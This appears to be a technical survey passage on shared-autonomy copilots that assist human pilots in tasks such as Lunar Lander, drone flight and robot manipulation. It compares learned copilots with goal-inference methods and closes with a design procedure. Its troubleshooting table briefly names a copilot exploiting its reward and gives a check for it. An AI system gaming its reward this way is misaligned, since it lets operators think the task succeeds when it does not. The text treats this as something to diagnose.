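The simplest other quantity to log is the difference between the command and the executed action, which shows when and how strongly the copilot acted. Designers should log its direction as well as its size. A copilot that always adds 0.1 of left thrust and one that alternates between 0.1 left and 0.1 right make corrections of the same average size, but only the first pushes the craft steadily to one side. The log doesn't show why the copilot pushed left. It may have been preventing a tilt or heading for the wrong site.

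For copilots that estimate action values, the log can include the *value gap*, the estimated value of the best action minus that of the pilot's command. A gap of 7 points means that the command's estimated future reward is 7 points lower than the best action's. The gap can distinguish urgent interventions from trivial ones. But the estimate comes from the same network that may be at fault, so a large gap is not independent evidence that the pilot made a mistake. The residual copilot's network estimates the value of a situation but not of each action, and the diffusion network estimates no values.

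McMahan and colleagues' selective copilot can also log a score for how many of the possible goals its alternative is better for. This score is not a belief about the pilot's goal. If the alternative is better for 80% of the goals, the pilot's goal may still be among the other 20%, and the score doesn't measure how likely that is.

The third useful log is the intervention rate in each situation. The rate matters more than the raw count because the craft may spend much longer in some situations than in others. Suppose a copilot intervened on 300 of 3,000 steps near the ground and on 100 of 200 steps at a steep tilt. It intervened more times near the ground, but its rate was 10% there and 50% at a steep tilt. Tan and colleagues mapped where their copilots intervened alongside all the positions the craft visited, which lets readers compare interventions with visits. They also chose settings that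 gave the copilots similar overall intervention rates, so that the maps would differ in where the copilots acted and not just in how often.

In Tan and colleagues' logs, rotation speed was distributed similarly whether or not the copilot intervened, unlike tilt and falling speed. They suggest that rotation may not matter much to the decision to intervene, or that the copilot acts before a dangerous spin develops. The logs can't show which explanation is right because they contain no dangerous spins. The designer could test this in a simulator by restarting the flight from just before an intervention, switching the copilot off and seeing whether the surrogate pilot starts to spin.

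A designer can also test the copilot directly, because its network is a function of the situation and the command. In Lunar Lander, a program can hold the situation fixed, try all six commands and record the resulting actions. If the actions are all the same, the pilot has no influence at that moment. If reversing a steering command reverses the action, the pilot still controls the direction. A diffusion copilot with random noise needs many runs per command, and a copilot with memory needs the same history each time. The test shows how the copilot responds to each command, but not which goal it is heading for.

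During a test, the experimenter can know the pilot's goal by assigning it or asking the pilot to name it. Logs from everyday use can show that a pilot keeps working against the copilot, but not what the pilot wants.

### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Few crashes but many timeouts | The copilot stabilizes too strongly | Ask a capable pilot to reach a distant target with the copilot on |
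| Reward rises but success does not | The copilot exploits the reward | Track success and each reward term separately during training |
| Safe finishes at the wrong goal | The pilot's commands have too little influence | Send no commands; then repeat the same start with two different goals |
| Skilled pilots do worse | The copilot corrects good commands | Test skilled people over many attempts; in simulation, count overrides of expert commands |
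| The copilot helps some pilots and harms others | Some pilots differ from those in training | Test unfamiliar simulated pilots; report results and compare commands person by person |
| Performance drifts although the copilot is unchanged | The pilot has adapted | Compare early and late commands; add unannounced placebo attempts |
| Assisted performance is good but unassisted skill lags | The pilot depends on the copilot | Test unassisted skill before and after practice, with a group that practises alone |

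## Choosing between a learned copilot and goal inference

The usual case for a learned copilot is that it is robust to wrong assumptions about people. The argument has four steps:

1. Explicit models of human behaviour are often wrong.
2. A wrong model misleads goal inference.
3. A learned copilot uses no model of human behaviour.
4. Therefore, a learned copilot is more robust than goal inference.

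Explicit human models are often wrong, and some of their errors mislead goal inference. But a learned copilot also depends on assumptions about people, which enter during training.

### How much harm a wrong model does

The noisy-rationality formula fails for Lunar Lander players who misjudge gravity, but it can work well on simpler tasks. Farhadi and colleagues fitted it to 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. On 194 further movements, the fitted model identified the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% of the time after half.

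The harm also depends on the kind of error. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a short-sighted person in a grid who walks to a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away to notice. A noisily rational person would do this only if the bottom reward were nearly as good as the top one, so a program that assumes noisy rationality infers that it is. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) looks at mistakes about which options a person had. For example, if a joystick cannot command diagonal movements, a pilot who wants to go diagonally may push left, and a program that assumes diagonals were available will infer a goal on the left. The worst of these mistakes make a program infer the opposite of what the person wants, but others do much less damage. A designer who has to guess which options the person had can therefore try to choose the guess that would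 do less harm if wrong.

The bound that Hong and colleagues proved under their smoothness condition puts a number on how much a better model helps:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $D$ is the average divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour, and $c$ measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. With $c=0.5$ and $D=0.1$, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 0.4, and halving $D$ halves this limit. Roughly, the condition rules out people who prefer chocolate to vanilla but switch to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate it.

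Poor goal inference can leave people worse off than no help. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Casper*, had 13 people carry out household tasks with a mobile robot. They succeeded in 76.4% of attempts when steering alone, but in only 45.0% with a Bayesian method that scored each goal by its distance from the gripper. In a separate test on recorded movements, such methods selected a box of sweetener as the place to pour pasta because the gripper had moved closer to the box than to the pan. The Bayesian method was built only for grasping, so the researchers' own system had to supply the skill the person wanted. The result is stronger evidence against using a crude rule on complicated tasks than against Bayesian inference in general.

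### Where a learned copilot makes its assumptions

Reinforcement learning looks for the copilot with the highest average return over the goals $g$ and pilots $h$ that appear in training:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{g,h\,\sim\,\text{training}}\big[J(\pi;\,g,h)\big]$$

A perfectly trained copilot would act like a Bayesian copilot that uses the frequency of each goal in training as its prior and the behaviour of the training pilots as its human model. Both affect what the copilot does, even though nobody has to write them down.

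Suppose there are two equally likely landing sites. Nine out of ten training pilots steer towards the right site 80% of the time, while the tenth has the controls backwards and does so 20% of the time. The copilot sees one command and does not know who sent it. After a "left" command, the left site is correct with probability

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$$

so the copilot learns to steer left. This is right for the first nine pilots, but the tenth reaches the intended site only 20% of the time, exactly as with a Bayesian copilot that assumes everyone steers normally. Training with varied pilots did not solve the problem, because the copilot cannot tell them apart. It would need to remember how this pilot's earlier attempts ended.

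Training without a task reward also depends on people. The training algorithm in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* takes a human policy as input, because the assistant gathers its experience alongside that human.

The table lists what each method assumes about goals, human behaviour, dynamics and reward, and whether the assumption enters in training or in use.

| Method | Goals | Human behaviour | Dynamics | Reward |
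|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javdani and colleagues | Use: fixed list | Use: noisy rationality | Use: known | Use: a cost function for each goal |
| Zurek and colleagues | Use: list that the user can extend | Use: noisy rationality, with reliability estimated | Use: a motion planner | Use: a cost function for each goal, written or learned |
| Farhadi and colleagues | Training and use: list | Training: simulated pilot. Both: noisy rationality | Training: simulator | Training: progress, safety and naming the right goal |
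| Fu and colleagues | Use: a language model proposes them | Use: commands point the way the robot would move | Use: basic movement functions | None; a language model writes the skills |
| Liu and colleagues (Casper) | Use: a vision-language model proposes them | Use: the same kind of model interprets the movement | Use: ready-made skills | None; designers supply the skills |
| Reddy and colleagues, minimal assumptions | Training: the goals that attempts cover | Training: the pilots who fly with it | Training: simulator for pretraining | Training: safety terms and a success signal |
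| Schaff and Walter | Training: safety terms must suit every goal | Training: imitation pilots | Training: simulator | Training: safety terms and a threshold |
| Yoneda and colleagues | Training: behaviours in the demonstrations | Use: the diffusion ratio must suit the pilot's errors | Training: simulator for most demonstrations | Training: mostly to produce the expert |
| McMahan and colleagues | Training and use: goals to compare | Use: an expert takes over after each action | Training: simulator | Training: goal-dependent reward for the expert |
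| Sha and colleagues | Training: one success test per task | Training: nearest-neighbour pilot | Training: calibrated simulator | Training: shaped terms and a success bonus |

The goal-inference methods in the first five rows mostly apply their assumptions while running, whereas the learned copilots mostly build them in during training. A designer can therefore quickly add a missing goal to a goal-inference method's list, but usually has to retrain a learned copilot to teach it a new one. Mistakes are also harder to notice in a learned copilot, because it has no belief about the user's goal to display. However, training can take in human behaviour that nobody knows how to describe, for example from five minutes of recordings of a clumsy operator.

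The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that a learned copilot can cope with errors nobody described if its training pilots made similar ones. It has no general advantage with an unfamiliar kind of pilot. For example, the thruster-only pilot never landed with a copilot trained for the lagging pilot.

### Direct comparisons

Reddy and colleagues compared the three versions of their copilot on Lunar Lander, which received either the pilot's raw command, a trained network's prediction of the goal, or the most probable goal according to Bayes' rule. With the lagging pilot, Bayesian inference worked best and the raw command worst, though the size of the benefit depended on the pilot tolerance $\alpha$.

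The test suited Bayesian inference because the pilot was near-optimal apart from its lag, so the human model was roughly right. The two versions that inferred a goal also used the flight history, whereas the raw-command version had no memory, which may explain part of the gap. Reddy and colleagues recommend Bayesian inference when the designer has a roughly correct human model, and the trained predictor when only the goals are known. They therefore advise against raw commands whenever the designer can list the goals.

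Du and colleagues tested what happens when the list of goals is wrong. In their grid world, a simulated person walks towards a goal but cannot move the blocks in the way, so an assistant moves them. One assistant inferred the goal from a list. The other had no list and moved blocks to increase the person's empowerment, which they computed from the number of different positions that random moves could reach. The table gives the results of 100 trials with the person boxed in at the centre of the grid.

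| Assistant | Success | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, two goals listed, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inference, two goals listed, right one missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inference, every square listed | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, no list | 100% | 4.8 |
| Assistant told the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The inferring assistant failed when it put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. Listing every square as a possible goal did not help, even though the list then included the right one. With the person in a corner, inference never fell below 90%, so its performance depends heavily on the layout. The empowerment assistant doesn't learn from commands, so the experiment is evidence about leaving out the goal list, not about learned copilots as such.

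The most direct recent comparison is the 2026 study by Farhadi and colleagues. Their system, BRACE, blends the pilot's command $a^h$ with the action $a^e$ of an expert program:

$$a=(1-w)\,a^h+w\,a^e$$

A network chooses the expert's share $w$ from the state, nearby obstacles and the belief over all the listed goals. The human model makes a command less likely the more it deviates from the best command for a goal:

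$$\pi_h(a^h\mid s,g)\;\propto\;\exp\big[-10\,(0.7\,\theta_g+0.3\,m_g)\big]$$

Here $\theta_g$ is the angle between the command and the direction of the goal, in radians, and $m_g$ is the relative error in the command's strength. If a command is 0.2 radians off for one goal and 0.6 off for another, with equal errors in strength, it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by $e^{2.8}\approx16$. Because a difference of 23 degrees changes the odds this much in one step, the system smooths the probabilities over time.

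Farhadi and colleagues describe two of the baselines as model-free, the value-threshold copilot of Reddy and colleagues and IDA, the selective copilot of McMahan and colleagues. IDA does need a set of goals, however. Twelve people moved a cursor to targets among obstacles with each method. In another condition, they set the expert's share themselves.

| | Unassisted | Value-threshold | IDA | Share set by user | BRACE |
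|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.1% | 89.8% | 92.5% | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| Time | 8.4 s | 5.6 s | 5.1 s | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

BRACE also won on the simulated task with three similar bins. On a simulated two-joint arm, the paper reports its margin over IDA as both 17.9% and 29.7%. Only 29.7% matches the reported rates of 4.8 targets per minute for BRACE and 3.7 for IDA.

These results favour goal inference, but the test conditions suited it. The targets were on the list of possible goals, and Farhadi and colleagues had calibrated the human model on recordings of people doing this kind of task. BRACE's interface also highlighted its inferred goal, which may have helped people correct it.

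Farhadi and colleagues also show that a fixed human model can be improved. They first trained the inference to identify known targets, then used the task reward to adjust it along with the control network. This raised success from 81.5% with the inference frozen to 94.9%. A well-calibrated belief can still lead to help at the wrong moment, and training on the reward corrects for that. BRACE is therefore partly a learned copilot, and it shares some of the same requirements, including a simulator, a simulated pilot and an expert. The expert need not be very good, though. The combined system still reached 90.5% with an expert that succeeded only 63.1% of the time on its own.

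A learned copilot can also outperform goal inference. In simulated drone landings, Backman and colleagues' copilot did better than Javdani and colleagues' goal-inference method, which ignored the drone's inertia.

### When the right goal may be missing

Designers of inference systems can make the system back off when no listed goal fits, as Zurek and colleagues do. After $t$ steps with $n$ controls, the simplest form of their reliability estimate for each goal is

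$$\hat\beta_g=\frac{t\,n}{2\,\Delta_g}$$

where $\Delta_g$ is how much more the pilot's path costs than the best path to $g$, assuming that the pilot finishes it perfectly from here. The pilot's share of control is $1/\hat\beta_g$ for the most likely goal, up to a maximum of 100%. After ten steps with three controls, an extra cost of 3 gives $\hat\beta_g=5$ and leaves the pilot with 20%. An extra cost of 30 gives $\hat\beta_g=0.5$, and the pilot gets full control. Unlike the belief, this estimate doesn't have to add up to 1 across the goals, so it can be low for all of them.

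Backing off does not help by itself, but people in the user study could teach the system a missing task with five demonstrations. For an unlisted location, the resulting assistance reduced effort compared with no assistance but did not make the movement more accurate. For pouring from a cup, a harder task, it reduced effort and made the movement more efficient.

Large pretrained models can now suggest the missing goals. In Casper, one vision-language model lists plausible pairs of a skill and an object in the scene, such as pouring into the pot. Another uses camera images and about 100 steps of the person's steering to pick the most likely pair. The system runs this step several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. If the person confirms with a key press, the robot carries out the skill by itself. Casper relies on what the model has learned about everyday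 life, for example that people pour pasta into pots, so it needs no formula for human behaviour.

In Liu and colleagues' study, 13 participants, all able-bodied, succeeded in 88.9% of attempts with Casper and 76.4% without assistance, and average completion times fell from 256 to 219 seconds. Casper did worse in Fu and colleagues' study, where it often inferred the wrong task and users complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Fu and colleagues ran it with a different AI model from the one its designers used, which may account for some of the errors.

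Their own method treats goal inference as a *particle filter*, a technique that tracks an unknown quantity with a changing set of guesses. Each guess, or particle, is a candidate goal such as "open the oven". A language model makes many independent proposals, and the program groups the ones that mean the same thing. It stops when it estimates that a new proposal would have at least a 95% chance of matching an earlier one:

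$$1-\frac{\text{goals proposed exactly once}}{\text{all proposals}}\;\ge\;0.95$$

With 40 proposals, two of which are unique, the result is exactly 95%. The program then drops the two unique goals, so the list may still omit an unusual wish. The method also caps each goal's probability at 95%. If the person's command points away from the robot's preferred movement for every goal, the method stops assisting and requests new proposals. When it assists, the robot's share is only 10%, so the person can always override it.

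In familiar scenes, the new method had a higher success rate than Casper and than SAPS, which blends joystick commands with a pretrained robot policy. On new tasks, it reached 100% success by the third try, compared with about 67% for SAPS. That comparison is uneven because participants repeated the new tasks only with the new method and so had more practice with it. The new method had similar success rates and completion times to plain steering, but people spent less time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred the new method.

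Neither study included a copilot trained by reinforcement learning. SAPS comes closest because it needs no goal list or human model, but its policy learned from demonstrations, not from the pilot's commands. It is therefore still unknown whether proposed goals beat a learned copilot on household tasks.

### Corrections that no goal describes

Inferring the goal sometimes helps little because the difficulty lies in the movement. An operator holding a nut above a bolt obviously wants to thread it, so the system can be certain of the goal from the start and the nut can still jam. The operator needs the nut tilted by a degree or shifted by a millimetre at the right moment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Casper's pairs of skills and objects can't express precise paths or styles of movement. Fu and colleagues likewise found that people had to fix fine-grained mistakes in skills written by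 a language model.

Goal inference also needs a way to reach each goal it identifies. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* trains a separate policy by imitation for every goal. For nut threading, this would require a robot that can already thread the nut, whereas a residual copilot only needs to improve on the operator's actions.

Some pilots' signals also fit no simple formula. The thruster-only pilot indicates the site with commands that would crash the craft, and users of the gaze-controlled interfaces look at the screen in ways that nobody has described with an equation. A system for these users has to learn from data. If the designer knows the possible goals, the system can still learn to predict the user's goal, so the designer can drop the formula and keep the list of goals.

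### A decision procedure

A designer can work through these questions in order:

1. **Is the goal really in doubt?** If it is obvious and the movement is the hard part, train a copilot to correct the movement.
2. **Can you list the goals, and can you keep the list up to date?** If so, infer the goal. Record the intended users pursuing known goals, and check how often a simple human model is confident and wrong. If this is rare, use Bayes' rule. If it is common, train a predictor on the recordings.
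3. **If you cannot list the goals, can you name them in words?** If an action and an object describe what people want, let a pretrained model propose goals, and ask for confirmation before any step that is hard to undo.
4. **If words don't work either, what do you have to learn from?** Use a success signal if someone can judge each attempt, demonstrations if experts can show good behaviour, or a safety constraint if you can only say what to avoid. If you know the dynamics and the unsafe regions, a conventional safety controller may need no learning at all.

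Whatever the choice, the pilot should be able to switch the assistance off, and the designer should test it against unassisted control.

**A feeding arm with a few known dishes.** Goal inference is the natural choice here because the user's intended dish is unknown but the list of options is short. A caregiver can add a dish without retraining the inference if the arm can already pick up that kind of food. The arm should start moving in directions that suit all the likely dishes instead of waiting for certainty, since waiting left people without help most of the time in Javdani and colleagues' feeding study. The designer should calibrate the human model on this particular user, because a tremor or a weak wrist may bias commands in one direction. If the user steers away from every dish, perhaps to push a napkin aside, the arm should return control.

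When the task is threading a nut by teleoperation, everyone knows the goal, so the designer should train a residual copilot like the one in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*. This requires a simulator of the parts, a success test, a few minutes of recordings and a camera system that tracks the parts' positions. The recordings should include the operators' habits. In that study, for example, operators tightened the nut in three turns of 60 degrees because their controller couldn't turn far enough in one movement. Before real use, the copilot needs testing with pilots it did not train with, since the study's copilot scored much lower at nut threading with one such pilot. It also needs an off switch for operators who want to unscrew the nut, because its reward favours tightening. If there are several bolts, the operator can choose one by moving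 the nut towards it.

**Flying to arbitrary viewpoints.** A list of possible goals is impractical here. In a room 10 metres square and 3 metres high, half-metre spacing gives 2,400 positions, and headings 10 degrees apart turn these into 86,400 viewpoints. Describing the goal in words helps if the pilot wants to look at the red chair, but not if the pilot is adjusting the framing of a shot. The pilot can see through the camera and aim it well, so the copilot should leave the viewpoint to the pilot and help with stability and collision avoidance. A residual copilot with a safety constraint can do this, as can a conventional safety controller if the designer has a map of the room.

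If the drone also has to land on a known pad, the designer can add that skill, as Reddy and colleagues did for their quadrotor. They picked a new random heading for every simulated training flight, so the copilot trained for any direction even though the real test used only four objects. The landing reward should apply only when the pilot wants to land. Otherwise, the copilot will pull the drone towards the pad while the pilot is trying to film something across the room.
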